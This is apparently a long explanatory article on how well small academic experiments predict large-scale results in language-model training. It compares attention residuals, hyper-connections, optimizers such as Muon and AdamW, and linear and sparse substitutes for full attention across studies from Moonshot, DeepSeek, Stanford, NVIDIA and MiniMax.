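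Loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens can be predicted without looking up an earlier word in the text. But one of the 12 tests, LAMBADA, asks for the last word of a passage, which often appeared earlier in it. The baseline got 42 percent of these right and sigmoid attention almost none. Zhao and colleagues say that scores on the other 11 tests each fell by 3 to 8 points. Across all 12 tests, these declines average at most 11 points, so they don't fully account for the drop of 16.

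In Google's re-test, a change called transparent attention also had a loss only 2 percent above the baseline's but scored 54.3 on SuperGLUE, compared with the baseline's 71.7. The Russian company Yandex had the same problem when choosing hyperparameters for a language model. According to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), ranking its trial runs by loss on held-out training text agreed with ranking them by test scores only 42 percent of the time. Measuring loss on text more similar to the tests raised the agreement to about 90 percent.

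A 2.4 percent gap in loss is also larger than it sounds, because loss falls slowly with scale. *Attention Residuals* (2026), by the Kimi team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI, fits a scaling exponent of 0.057 to its baseline's total loss. On that curve, closing a 2.4 percent gap takes about 1.5 times as much compute.

### Hyper-connections in DeepSeek-V4

Two of the ideas that failed in Tencent's re-test now appear in some of the largest open-weight models. The first is hyper-connections. A standard residual connection carries one list of numbers per token from block to block, while hyper-connections carry several parallel copies. Learned weights combine the copies into the single list that each block expects, distribute the block's output across the copies, and mix the copies with one another.

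*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developer's own report, confirms that both V4 models use a modified form of hyper-connections. The models have 1.6 trillion and 284 billion parameters, and DeepSeek pretrained each on more than 32 trillion tokens. DeepSeek found that the original form often made training unstable in models with many layers. If the mixing enlarged the numbers by 10 percent at each of 60 layers, they would grow about 300-fold. DeepSeek therefore adopted the constraint from *mHC* (2025). The mixing weights can't be negative, and every row and column of the mixing matrix must sum to one, so mixing can't enlarge the numbers overall. Zhao and colleagues write that the earlier DeepSeek-V3 already used hyper-connections, but DeepSeek lists them as new in V4.

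Tencent's test is weak evidence about either form. Tencent's software gave no access to a block's input, so the team built a simplified version with two copies, one of them a running average of past outputs, and left out most of the mixing. Moonshot tested a light version of the constrained form on five mixture-of-experts models with 194 to 528 million active parameters (those used for a given token). The loss was lower than the baseline's at every size, by 0.019 to 0.026. DeepSeek's modification probably matters more than the scale at which DeepSeek trains, since the constrained form already helps in small models.

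### Attention residuals in Kimi K3

Attention residuals apply attention across a model's layers. Each block receives a weighted average of the earlier blocks' outputs instead of their plain sum, with softmax weights that depend on the token. Moonshot's 2.8-trillion-parameter model Kimi K3 uses them, according to its launch post, Kimi (2026). *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026), which analyses K3's parameters, reports that K3 divides its 93 layers into eight groups and averages over group totals instead of individual outputs. This saves memory and communication between chips. Moonshot says K3 has about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of its predecessor, but that figure covers all the changes to design, training and data together.

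*Attention Residuals* tests the idea by itself. On the same five small models, the grouped form lowered the loss by 0.020 to 0.026, although Moonshot had chosen the hyperparameters for the baseline. At the largest size, the compute-equivalent gain was 1.25. The fitted scaling exponents were nearly identical, 0.058 with the change and 0.057 without it, so there is no sign that the gain shrinks as models grow. The change adds less than 4 percent to the running time when training across many chips, leaving a net gain of about 1.2. Moonshot also trained a model with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, on 1.4 trillion tokens. With attention residuals, it scored higher than the baseline on 14 of 15 tests and tied on the other.

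Yandex then independently confirmed that attention residuals help. On models with 5 to 15 billion parameters, they lowered the loss by about 0.017 and raised several test scores by 3 to 5 points. The company adopted them for its 80-billion-parameter model.

In Tencent's test, by contrast, the loss was 13 percent higher than the baseline's. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the method may need larger models or mixtures of experts. Model size is unlikely to be the reason, because Moonshot's five small models took between about 4×10^19 and 5×10^20 operations to train, a range that includes Tencent's 1.7×10^20. Four A100 GPUs running at peak speed could train the largest of Moonshot's five in under five days.

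The implementation is a more likely cause. Zhao and colleagues say they checked theirs line by line, but their published formula differs from Moonshot's. Moonshot starts the learned part of the weights at exactly zero and warns that training is otherwise unstable, while Tencent started it at small random values. Tencent also divided the scores by the square root of the list length, about 45, and Moonshot's formula does not. Smaller scores make it much harder for the network to learn to weight some earlier outputs far more than others, so each block may have received a nearly equal average of everything before it. Nobody has published a test of whether this explains the failure. Neither team found any gain from DenseFormer, a simpler way of mixing earlier outputs that uses the same weights for every token.

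### What a small re-test can miss

Even with correct code, Tencent's test could easily have missed a gain the size of Moonshot's. Going from 1.2 to 3 billion parameters took about 2.5 times as much compute and raised the baseline's score by 1.6 points. At that rate, a method with a compute-equivalent gain of 1.25 would add about 0.4 points, a z-score of 1.9. A z-score of 3 would require a gain of about 1.4. These estimates are rough because the larger baseline had only one run, but they mean that most of the 19 changes could save a company a useful amount of compute and still fail the test.

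Running each method more times or tuning each one separately would reduce this problem. Both take more compute, and the team already lacked the compute budget for eight more runs of the smaller model. Zhao and colleagues also rejected separate tuning on principle, because it would let effort differ between methods. But their fixed settings are also biased, because the community developed them for Transformers much like the baseline. They concede that HybridNorm might train at 3 billion parameters with other settings.

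Small experiments also produce false positives. Yandex tried several ways of rewriting factual web pages so that a model would learn more from them. Several of these methods raised test scores in short, small runs, but the gains lost statistical significance when Yandex combined the methods, moved them to its real training setup, or applied them at a larger scale. The company kept three kinds of rewriting and had to revise them substantially before they helped in full-scale pretraining.

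## Optimizers proposed to replace Adam

Researchers can also keep the same network and change the optimizer, the rule that turns the errors on each batch into changes to the parameters. For most of the past decade, companies trained nearly all their large language models with AdamW, a refinement of an earlier optimizer, Adam. Researchers have proposed dozens of replacements and have often reported that the new optimizers halve the cost of training. Companies have used one of these, Muon, to train models with more than a trillion parameters, although several careful studies found that its advantage over AdamW was modest.

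### How AdamW and Muon change the parameters

After each batch, the training program computes the gradient, which contains a number for each parameter measuring how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. The simplest optimizer subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the parameters. This works poorly when some of these numbers are thousands of times larger than others, because a multiple that suits one parameter is far too large or too small for another.

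AdamW keeps two running averages for each parameter w, one of its gradient g and one of the gradient's square:

m ← β₁·m + (1 − β₁)·g

v ← β₂·v + (1 − β₂)·g²

w ← w − η·m/(√v + ε) − η·λ·w

Here η is the learning rate, β₁ and β₂ set how slowly the averages forget old batches, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The first average smooths out differences between batches. Dividing by √v gives each parameter a step of roughly the same size, whatever the scale of its gradient. The last term, weight decay, pulls every parameter slightly towards zero.

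Muon works on whole matrices, the tables of numbers that hold most of a Transformer's parameters. Every matrix M equals a product UΣVᵀ, in which V and U contain perpendicular input and output directions, and Σ contains one number per direction, its singular value, which measures how strongly the matrix acts along it. Muon keeps a running average M of the gradient matrix, as AdamW does, but then sets all the singular values to 1. The update is

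W ← W − η·UVᵀ

Suppose the gradient is a two-by-two matrix with 10 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Muon changes both diagonal entries to 1, so both directions get an equal step although the gradient is 100 times as large in one as in the other. AdamW's first step would be the same in this case because each direction corresponds to a single parameter.

The two optimizers differ when the gradient's strong and weak directions don't line up with individual parameters. Rotating the same gradient by 45 degrees gives a matrix with 5.05 in both diagonal positions and 4.95 in the other two. AdamW scales these four similar numbers separately and changes every parameter by the same amount. The resulting update has singular values of 2 and 0, so it has no component in the weak direction. Muon still produces diag(1, 1), which takes equal steps in both directions.

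Computing U and V exactly is slow on GPUs. Muon instead divides M by its overall size to get X, then usually repeats one calculation five times:

X ← 3.4445·X − 4.7750·(XXᵀ)X + 2.0315·(XXᵀ)²X

Each round changes the singular values and leaves the directions alone. For diag(10, 0.1), the singular values develop as follows:

| Round | Strong direction | Weak direction |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 0.01 |
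| 1 | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 1.11 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The result is diag(0.70, 0.70) instead of diag(1, 1), but the values in the two directions are now equal, and the learning rate can make up for the common factor.

SOAP, another matrix method, tracks which rows and columns of the gradient tend to change together. It rotates the gradient to axes where these correlations disappear, applies Adam there, and rotates the result back. Sophia treats each parameter separately, as AdamW does, but divides the update by an estimate of how quickly the gradient changes as that parameter changes.

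These methods differ in memory use and training time. Yu, Heo and colleagues (2026) report in *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* that SOAP needs about 4.5 times as much memory as AdamW for its running statistics, while Muon needs half as much as AdamW. On a model with 760 million parameters, Muon took 1.15 times as long as AdamW to finish the same number of steps, and SOAP took 2.31 times as long.

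### Claimed speedups against a tuned AdamW

Sophia's developers reported that it trained language models twice as fast as AdamW. Several later papers claimed a twofold speedup for other optimizers, one claimed threefold, and SOAP's developers claimed 1.4-fold. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2026) re-tested ten of the proposed replacements at Stanford University. It was first published in 2025 and revised in October 2026. It measures speedup as the compute-equivalent gain at a fixed model size, counted in training tokens, so this measure leaves out the computation needed for the update itself.

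Much of the claimed speedup came from a weak baseline, as with the methods that Kaddour and colleagues re-tested. Many of the papers reported results on a model of about 100 million parameters, trained with settings from the GPT-3 paper. Wen and colleagues found that tuning only the learning rate in this setup made AdamW almost twice as fast. A new optimizer no better than a well-tuned AdamW could therefore appear to nearly halve training time.

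Wen and colleagues tuned every optimizer, including the AdamW baseline, by the same procedure. They started from settings like those in each optimizer's original paper and tried a list of values for one hyperparameter at a time. They kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and continued until no single change helped. For AdamW, the search covered the learning rate, weight decay, batch size and several other settings. This method can miss improvements that require changing two settings at once.

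A full hyperparameter search was practical only for small models, so the team ran it in six settings and identified the hyperparameters whose best values changed with scale. It then re-tuned only those in six larger settings. For models with 1.2 billion parameters, it predicted the best values from a fitted formula. A full search for AdamW at that size improved on the predicted values by at most 0.003.

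Wen and colleagues also varied the number of training tokens per parameter, testing 20, 40, 80 and 160. DeepMind's Chinchilla work recommended about 20, but companies often use far more, since a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run.

None of the proposed optimizers was more than 1.4 times as fast as tuned AdamW. Those that treat each parameter separately averaged less than 1.2 times its speed, while matrix methods, including Muon and SOAP, reached about 1.3 times on models of up to 520 million parameters. The matrix methods' speedup rose with the number of tokens per parameter but fell with model size. At 1.2 billion parameters it was only about 1.1 times, and a minor variant of AdamW did as well as Muon. After 193 billion tokens, the 1.2-billion-parameter model trained with Muon had a lower loss than the one trained with AdamW but did not score better on ten tests, averaging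 66.98 percent against 67.15 percent.

Sophia gave no significant speedup on models with fewer than 500 million parameters. Its developers had tuned AdamW's learning rate, but Wen and colleagues traced the originally reported speedup to software that did not fully shuffle the training text. Incomplete shuffling made AdamW's best learning rate much lower, so ordinary care in tuning could not have made the comparison fair.

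Wen and colleagues also used 16 runs to fit one scaling law for AdamW and one for Muon. The laws predict that Muon would end with a slightly higher loss than AdamW on a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 20 tokens per parameter. If correct, this would be a strong example of an academic method losing its advantage at scale, but the prediction extrapolates to a model about six times larger than any in the study.

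### Whether Muon's gain shrinks with model size

Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, argue that extrapolations of this kind are unreliable. They trained models with 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters on 30 to 200 tokens per parameter, and first fitted the usual formula separately for each optimizer:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens, and E the irreducible error, as before. The team then left out one run at a time and repeated the fit. AdamW's A came out as 4,966 with a standard deviation of 4,612, but the predicted curve hardly changed. Over a narrow range of sizes, a larger A with a larger α gives almost the same losses as a smaller A with a smaller α, so the data can't determine A or α.

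The values for the two optimizers also conflict. The exponent β was 0.27 for Muon and 0.38 for AdamW, which alone would mean Muon's advantage shrinks as the training text grows. But E was 1.90 for Muon and 2.11 for AdamW, which would mean AdamW could never catch up. The two values of E should have matched, because E is supposed to reflect the unpredictability of the text, which was the same for both.

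Volkova and colleagues therefore fitted all five numbers to AdamW alone and kept them for every optimizer. Each challenger then got just two numbers of its own:

loss = A/(ρ_N·N)^α + B/(ρ_D·D)^β + E

An optimizer with ρ_D = 2 gets a model to learn as much from a given amount of text as AdamW would from twice as much. Muon's ρ_D was 2.08 on one family of models and 1.41 on another with a different design and training text. SOAP's was 2.57 and 1.75. The other factor, ρ_N, stayed close to 1. The team fitted shared and separate laws to models with fewer than a billion parameters, then used them to predict the losses at 1.5 billion. The shared law had less than half the error of the separate ones.

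However, sharing the exponents largely assumes that an optimizer's advantage does not change with scale, because it makes the data advantage a constant factor. Better predictions at 1.5 billion parameters support this assumption, but that size is only slightly beyond those in the fit. The shared formula also matches the runs it was fitted to less closely than the separate fit does, with a reported error for Muon at least six times as large.

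Tuning could explain part of the disagreement. Volkova and colleagues tuned all the hyperparameters on their smallest models, then re-tuned only the learning rate. According to Wen and colleagues, Muon needs only its learning rate re-tuned as scale changes, while AdamW also needs a new weight decay, batch size and warmup (the initial period in which the learning rate rises). If so, AdamW was increasingly under-tuned in Volkova's larger models, which would make Muon's advantage look steadier than it was.

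The advantage in tokens also shrank when Volkova and colleagues measured running time on eight GPUs instead, with Muon's factor falling to 1.01 and SOAP's to 1.44. They warn that these figures depend heavily on the software.

### Why very large batches favour Muon

A third group, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), found that different optimizers performed best. For *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, they trained about 2,900 models at the Swiss university EPFL, using roughly 30,000 GPU-hours. On models with 720 million parameters, the two best optimizers were AdEMAMix and MARS, variants of AdamW that reduce the random variation in its updates. SOAP beat AdamW in runs of up to about 20 tokens per parameter, but AdamW did better in longer ones. Sophia's loss grew out of control in longer runs with small batches.

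Wen and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to batch size. The most thoroughly tuned experiments by Semenov and colleagues used batches of about 16,000 or 131,000 tokens, while those by Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. The gradient computed from a batch is an estimate of the gradient over all text, and its random error shrinks with the square root of the batch size. With small batches, much of each step is noise, so optimizers that average out the noise do well. Batch size can't explain the results of the 720-million-parameter runs, which used a million tokens per batch. Wen and colleagues attribute those results to learning rates that were too low, some of them carried over from smaller models.

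Industrial batches are larger still, because a cluster splits each batch among its chips, and with small batches thousands of chips would spend too much of their time exchanging results. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) at the chip company NVIDIA compared the optimizers on models with up to 72 billion parameters, 8 billion of them active for any one token. Their smallest standard batch was 25 million tokens. They report that Muon and SOAP remained stable and efficient at batches of up to 100 million tokens, while AdamW's results got worse as the batch grew.

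The largest model tested was trained on a trillion tokens. Muon reached a lower loss with batches of 50 million tokens than AdamW did with 25 million, without the sudden jumps in loss seen with AdamW. Muon averaged higher than AdamW on programming tests (63.5 against 59.0) but lower on mathematics (80.8 against 84.0).

A larger batch improves the estimate of the gradient but leaves fewer updates for the same number of tokens. A trillion tokens provide about 61 million updates with batches of 16,000 tokens and only 10,000 with batches of 100 million, so each update must make far more progress. Large batches leave little noise to average away, so the direction of the step matters more. In the two-by-two example, AdamW's update went entirely into the strong direction. A higher learning rate would have made it overshoot there without making any progress in the weak one, while Muon's update can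 grow in both directions at once. This explanation is plausible but untested. Khona and colleagues offer a related hypothesis, that AdamW's average of squared gradients becomes badly calibrated when the noise falls.

To save computing power, Khona and colleagues did not tune each optimizer separately, which weakens the comparison. They matched the typical size of Muon's and SOAP's updates to AdamW's, and raised the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size. AdamW might handle large batches somewhat better with its own settings.

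Large batches also make Muon's extra work small relative to the gradient computation. Orthogonalising an n-by-n matrix with five rounds takes about 30n³ operations, regardless of batch size, while computing the gradient for that matrix takes about 6n² operations per token. With B tokens in the batch, the extra work is therefore about 5n/B of the gradient computation. That is 47 percent for matrices 384 wide and 4,096 tokens per batch, but under 0.1 percent for matrices 4,096 wide and 25 million tokens.

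*When Does Muon Actually Win* (Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues, 2026) compared Muon with AdamW on a single A100. Muon reached a lower final loss in every paired run on the same data, but its updates took 56 to 63 percent of the training time on language models, compared with about 9 percent for AdamW. Given equal time, AdamW was ahead by 3 to 7 percent on a measure that averages the loss over the whole run. Someone with one GPU could reasonably have rejected Muon on this evidence.

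| Study | Parameters | Tokens per batch | Muon compared with AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akhtar and colleagues (language models) | 18–34 million | 4,096 | Better for equal data, worse for equal time |
| Volkova and colleagues | 50 million–1.5 billion | 0.5 million | Needs 1.4 or 2.1 times less data, depending on model family |
| Wen and colleagues | 130 million–1.2 billion | At least 0.4 million | Up to 1.4 times as fast, falling to 1.1 |
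| Khona and colleagues | 30–72 billion | 25–100 million | Better, and stable at batches where AdamW gets worse |

The advantage that Wen and colleagues saw shrink as models grew may therefore return with larger batches. None of the four studies tuned both optimizers separately at batches of tens of millions of tokens, so the size of Muon's advantage under industrial conditions remains uncertain.

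### From a speed contest to DeepSeek-V4

Keller Jordan and six collaborators published Muon in 2024. It grew out of public contests to train a small model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. According to its PyPI page, Muon improved the speed record for training a model to match the smallest GPT-2 by a factor of 1.35. It also cut the record for training an image classifier from 3.3 to 2.6 seconds on one A100. By the definition used here, Muon is an academic method, tested on budgets that almost any university group could afford.

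Moonshot AI took up Muon in early 2025 and tested it on a language model called Moonlight. *AdaMuon* (2025) describes two obstacles that Moonshot had to remove. The first was that the numbers in the weight matrices could grow too large for the 16-bit format GPUs store them in. To prevent this, Moonshot added weight decay, which the original Muon did not apply to these matrices. Weight decay also matters at small scale, since Semenov and colleagues found that Muon did much better with it at all three model sizes they compared.

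The second obstacle was that a model still needs AdamW for some parameters, such as those that aren't in matrices, and the two optimizers needed different learning rates. An orthogonalised m-by-n matrix has entries with a typical size of 1/√max(m, n), which is 1/64 for a matrix 4,096 wide. Moonshot multiplied the update by √max(m, n) to bring the typical size to 1, then by 0.2, about the size of AdamW's updates. It could then reuse the learning rate it had tuned for AdamW. *MeqMuon* (2026) reports that Kimi K2, Moonshot's trillion-parameter model of 2025, used the same 0.2 and DeepSeek-V4 used 0.18.

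Moonshot reported that Muon needed only about half as much compute as AdamW. Wen and colleagues object that Moonshot tested with only about 20 training tokens per parameter, kept some settings the same for both optimizers, and compared models partway through training, when the ranking can differ from the final one. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with Muon, adding a step that limits how large attention scores can become.

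DeepSeek trains most of the parameters in both V4 models with Muon, citing faster learning and more stable training. It still uses AdamW for the layers that convert tokens to vectors and back, and for the normalization weights. Batches for the larger model grew to 94.4 million tokens, close to the largest in NVIDIA's study. By the usual approximation, training that model took about 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly ten billion times what an A100 can perform in the 2.6 seconds that the image record took.

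*DeepSeek-V4* describes a good deal of engineering behind this. AdamW updates each parameter separately, so a program can split a matrix across many chips, but Muon needs the whole matrix in one place. DeepSeek assigns complete matrices to chips, using a packing algorithm to balance the load, although some chips then repeat one another's work. The chips process matrices of the same shape together. DeepSeek also runs ten rounds of orthogonalisation instead of five, with different coefficients in the last two, which would move the 0.70 in the earlier example to about 1.00. DeepSeek normalizes the inputs to the attention scores, so it doesn't need Moonshot's limit on them.

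SOAP also needed changes before it worked at this scale. To save time, its original software recalculated the rotation only about every ten steps and left out the newest gradient. Khona and colleagues found that this made the loss oscillate with very large batches. A model with 621 million parameters recovered, but one with 8 billion did not. Recalculating at every step with the newest gradient fixed the problem, and a better way of estimating the correlations made training even steadier. The modified SOAP slightly outperformed Muon, and NVIDIA's researchers recommend it where memory allows.

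PyTorch, the software library in which most researchers build neural networks, now includes Muon and offers Moonshot's rescaling as an option. Adoption is not universal. NVIDIA trained the original version of Nemotron 3 Nano, the company's 30-billion-parameter model in its study, with AdamW. The companies with the strongest closed models rarely disclose their optimizers, so outsiders can't tell whether they have also replaced AdamW with Muon.

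## Cheaper substitutes for full attention

Muon and similar optimizers reduce the computation needed for training but leave the network unchanged. Other researchers have tried to replace full attention, the standard attention block and the part of the network whose computation grows fastest. Each token draws on every earlier token, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. Several university groups invented substitutes whose computation grows only in proportion to the length. At first these did worse than full attention, and one company that built large models with them went back to it. Several of the largest open-weight models of 2026 now combine them with full attention.

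### The cost of a million tokens

For each token, an attention block computes a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. To score an earlier token, the block multiplies the current token's query by the earlier token's key, entry by entry, and adds up the products. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and the output is the weighted sum of the earlier tokens' values. The block scores every token against every token before it, so a text of N tokens requires about N²/2 scores.

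A model described by Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, shows what this costs. It has 109 billion parameters, 6 billion of them active for any one token. Each of its 41 layers runs 64 copies of the attention calculation side by side, called heads, with lists of 128 numbers. Scoring one pair takes about 256 operations, and adding the weighted value to the output takes another 256. A million tokens form 5×10^11 pairs, so one layer needs

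5×10^11 × 512 × 64 ≈ 1.6×10^16 operations

Attention in all 41 layers needs 6.7×10^17 operations, which would take an A100 about 36 minutes at peak speed. The rest of the network, at two operations per active parameter and token, needs only 1.2×10^16, or 38 seconds. With a text of 4,096 tokens, attention takes about a quarter as many operations as everything else. A substitute that needs fewer operations therefore saves little computation when a company pretrains on short texts, but a great deal when a user gives the model a whole software project.

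Full attention also needs more memory as the text gets longer, because the model stores the key and value of every earlier token to avoid recomputing them. FlashAttention, a widely used method, runs full attention faster on GPUs and gives exactly the same result, but the computation still grows quadratically with the length of the text.

### Linear attention, DeltaNet and Mamba

Softmax is what forces the program to handle every pair separately, because each weight depends on all the scores together. Without softmax, the weight is just the score, and the program can add things up in a different order:

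Σ (q·kᵢ) vᵢ = (Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ) q

Full attention compares the query q with each key kᵢ in turn. Linear attention first combines all the keys and values into one matrix, then multiplies that matrix by the query. Each new token adds its own key and value to the matrix, so the program never looks back at earlier tokens. If each query, key and value has 128 numbers, updating and reading the matrix takes about 65,000 operations per head and token. One layer with 64 heads then needs about 4.2×10^12 operations for a million tokens, about 1/3,900 of the figure for full attention. The matrix also stays the same size however long the text is.

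The original version still applied a simple function to the queries and keys and divided by the sum of the scores. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) proves that such a layer is a kind of recurrent network that carries a fixed-size memory from token to token, as the LSTM does.

Linear attention has a fixed-size memory, so it has to lose some information. If the text first links a key to the value 5 and later to 9, linear attention adds the two values, and a query for that key returns 14. Different keys also interfere with each other unless they are perpendicular, and a head with 128-number keys can have at most 128 mutually perpendicular ones.

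DeltaNet corrects the first fault by looking up what the matrix already holds for a key and writing only the difference. It finds 5, adds 4, and the query returns 9. A number β between 0 and 1, which the network computes afresh from each token, sets how much of the difference to write. Here β is 1. Gated DeltaNet keeps β and adds a second such number, α, which shrinks the whole old matrix so that the network can forget:

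S ← αS + β·k(v − αSᵀk)ᵀ

Here S is the matrix, stored with keys along its rows. Mamba belongs to another family, the state-space models, whose mathematics comes from control engineering. It also carries a fixed-size state and computes from each token how much to keep. The gates and other additions improve performance. *2Mamba2Furious* (2026) reports that, in tests on models with about 300 million parameters, the second version of Mamba did much better than plain linear attention and came close to full attention.

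These recurrent layers come largely from academia. Researchers at the Idiap institute and EPFL in Switzerland, with a colleague at the University of Washington, published linear attention in 2020. DeltaNet came from the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA in 2021. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology later made it run fast on GPUs and worked with NVIDIA to add the forgetting gate α. Mamba's inventors worked at Carnegie Mellon and Princeton.

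Sparse attention is a different approach, which companies have done more to develop. It keeps softmax but lets each token attend to only some of the earlier ones. The simplest form is a sliding window over, for example, the last 128 tokens. Newer forms use a small extra network to pick out the relevant parts of the whole text.

### Ten designs at five sizes

*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022), from Google, was the first broad test of how such designs scale. It covered more than 100 models of ten designs. The reported range is 15 million to 40 billion parameters, although the largest model in the main results has 29.6 billion and only one design went past 3 billion. Every model trained for the same number of steps on the same web text, then on a mixture of language tests. The table gives SuperGLUE scores for six of the designs. Each column is labelled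 by the size of the standard Transformer, and the other designs in it have somewhat different numbers of parameters and operations.

| Design | 16 million | 60 million | 223 million | 738 million | 2.9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Transformer | 56.9 | 65.3 | 74.0 | 78.3 | 81.5 |
| Evolved Transformer | 57.1 | 66.2 | 70.5 | 77.1 | 78.3 |
| Gated feed-forward block | 57.0 | 67.4 | 74.5 | 74.3 | 82.9 |
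| Mixture of softmaxes | 57.9 | 67.1 | 73.9 | 79.7 | 81.4 |
| Switch (mixture of experts) | 63.8 | 68.0 | 74.1 | 75.8 | 75.2 |
| Performer (linear attention) | 48.8 | 51.1 | 53.4 | 52.4 | Not run |

The Evolved Transformer, which Google found by automatic search, beat the standard design at the two smallest sizes and lost to it at the three largest. As the models grew, the best design in the table changed from the Switch Transformer to a gated feed-forward block, then to a mixture of softmaxes, and back to the gated block. Switch led early partly because models with the same size label were not equally large. Its smallest version had 174 million parameters and used almost three times as many operations as the smallest standard model. Tay and colleagues also warn that they scaled up Switch's largest version badly.

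Tay and colleagues then fitted a line to each design's pretraining performance against its operations. The standard Transformer had the steepest slope, at 0.54, while Performer's was 0.25. When Performer grew from 224 million to 739 million parameters, its pretraining error fell by 2.7 percent, compared with 8.4 percent for the Transformer. They advised caution about committing an expensive run to a design that drastically changes attention, and thought this risk might explain why the leading language models of the time were fairly plain Transformers.

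The study is good evidence that rankings change with size, but weaker evidence against current forms of linear attention. Performer never had an advantage, scoring 8 points below the Transformer at the smallest size and 26 below at the largest it reached. At that largest size it used only 4 percent fewer operations than the Transformer, because the texts were too short for its savings to show. It also lacked DeltaNet's correction and a forgetting gate. All the designs used the same training recipe, and the gated block's drop at 738 million parameters suggests that single scores can be off by several points.

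### MiniMax changes course twice

The Chinese company MiniMax tried linear attention at a scale no university could afford. Its 2025 models MiniMax-Text-01 and M1 alternated full attention with layers of Lightning Attention, a fast form of linear attention. In October 2025 it released M2, which went back to full attention in all 62 layers and has 230 billion parameters, 9.8 billion of them active. Many people asked why, so MiniMax (2025) published an explanation.

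When MiniMax was developing Text-01, its small hybrid models matched full attention on the usual tests of knowledge, mathematics and long documents. At larger scale, the hybrid was clearly worse at problems that require linking several facts in sequence. MiniMax created a measure of this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up. But nobody knew whether the measure would still predict real performance in a larger model, or what other weaknesses the tests had missed. Checking takes a lot of compute, because harder tasks need more trials to distinguish a real difference from chance.

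The size of the model and the difficulty of the tests changed together, so this case doesn't clearly show that the method loses at scale. A small model can't solve problems that need long chains of reasoning with any kind of attention, so a small experiment could not have exposed the weakness. MiniMax gives no scores for the weakness, so outsiders cannot tell how large it was.

MiniMax's other reason was software. In theory, linear attention takes less compute than full attention once the text reaches a few thousand tokens, but in practice GPUs running it often wait for data from memory. Linear attention is also far more sensitive to rounding, and M1 had serious precision problems during reinforcement learning. Prefix caching is harder too. When a request begins with text the model has already read, as happens constantly in conversations and programming, the company serving the model reuses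 its stored work. With full attention, it can cut the stored keys and values at any token. A recurrent layer's matrix blends everything up to one point, so the company must save copies along the way. Speculative decoding has the same difficulty, because the system drafts several tokens using little compute and then discards those the main model rejects. MiniMax thought all of these problems could be solved.

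MiniMax's technical report, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), includes an ablation that compares full attention with a different substitute, a hybrid that uses sliding windows in some layers.

| Test | Full attention | Sliding-window hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Finding common words in 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
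| Finding common words in 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Translation learned from material in the prompt | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), after fine-tuning | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| XBench (web research), after fine-tuning | 58.0 | 63.0 |

The hybrid worked on short texts but failed on long ones, where a substitute for full attention is supposed to help. This is weak evidence about linear attention, which keeps at least a compressed record of text outside any window.

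The comparison also put sliding windows at a disadvantage, because MiniMax made the hybrids by converting models already trained with full attention and continuing to pretrain them for hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. According to the company's analysis, the attention heads that look things up form early in pretraining, and later training hardly changes them. The first ablation of its next design supports this analysis.

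That design, MiniMax Sparse Attention, appeared in June 2026 in M3, a model with about 428 billion parameters that can read a million tokens. In each layer, a small index branch scores all the earlier text in blocks of 128 tokens and selects 16 blocks, always including the current one. Ordinary softmax attention then runs over those blocks, which hold at most 2,048 tokens. The index branch can't learn directly from the choice of blocks, so an additional loss trains its scores to match the weights of the main attention.

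The reduction in computation follows from the formulas that Lai and colleagues give. The index uses only 4 queries per token instead of 64 and does not collect values. If its lists are also 128 numbers long, it takes 5.1×10^14 operations per layer for a million tokens. Attention over the chosen blocks adds 0.7×10^14. The total is about 28 times smaller than for full attention, in line with the 28.4 they report. But the index still scans every pair of tokens, so the number of operations grows quadratically, and the reduction can never exceed a factor of 32. On an H800 GPU, the measured speedup was 14.2 times for reading a million tokens and 7.6 times for writing.

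Lai and colleagues trained the 109-billion-parameter model described above on 3 trillion tokens three times, once with full attention, once with sparse attention almost from the start, and once with a switch to sparse attention after 2.6 trillion tokens. By the usual approximation, each run took about 1.1×10^23 FLOP, or more than two and a half years on four A100s. The first two runs had nearly identical loss curves. The model trained with sparse attention almost from the start scored 67.2 on MMLU against 67.0 for full attention, 77.7 against 76.2 on school mathematics, and 77.5 against 75.0 on finding information in 32,000 tokens. The model converted to sparse attention late in training did worse than that model on most tests, scoring 73.7 against 77.7 on school mathematics and 57.9 against 64.0 on a programming test. After extra training on long texts, it was about level with full attention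 at 128,000 tokens.

MiniMax moved from a mixture that used linear attention to full attention, and then to a substitute that keeps softmax. Lai and colleagues chose this substitute partly to reuse existing software and hardware, which avoids the objection raised in 2025. Each token in M3 still attends to exact keys and values, so the model no longer uses the matrix that blends them, which was the distinctive academic idea.

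### Models that kept recurrent layers

Other companies made the opposite choice. LMSYS, an organisation that develops software for running models, reports in its post *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) that Alibaba has combined Gated DeltaNet with full attention in its models from Qwen3.5 through Qwen3.8. The hosting company Vultr lists the largest Qwen3.8 as having 2.4 trillion parameters and 92 layers.

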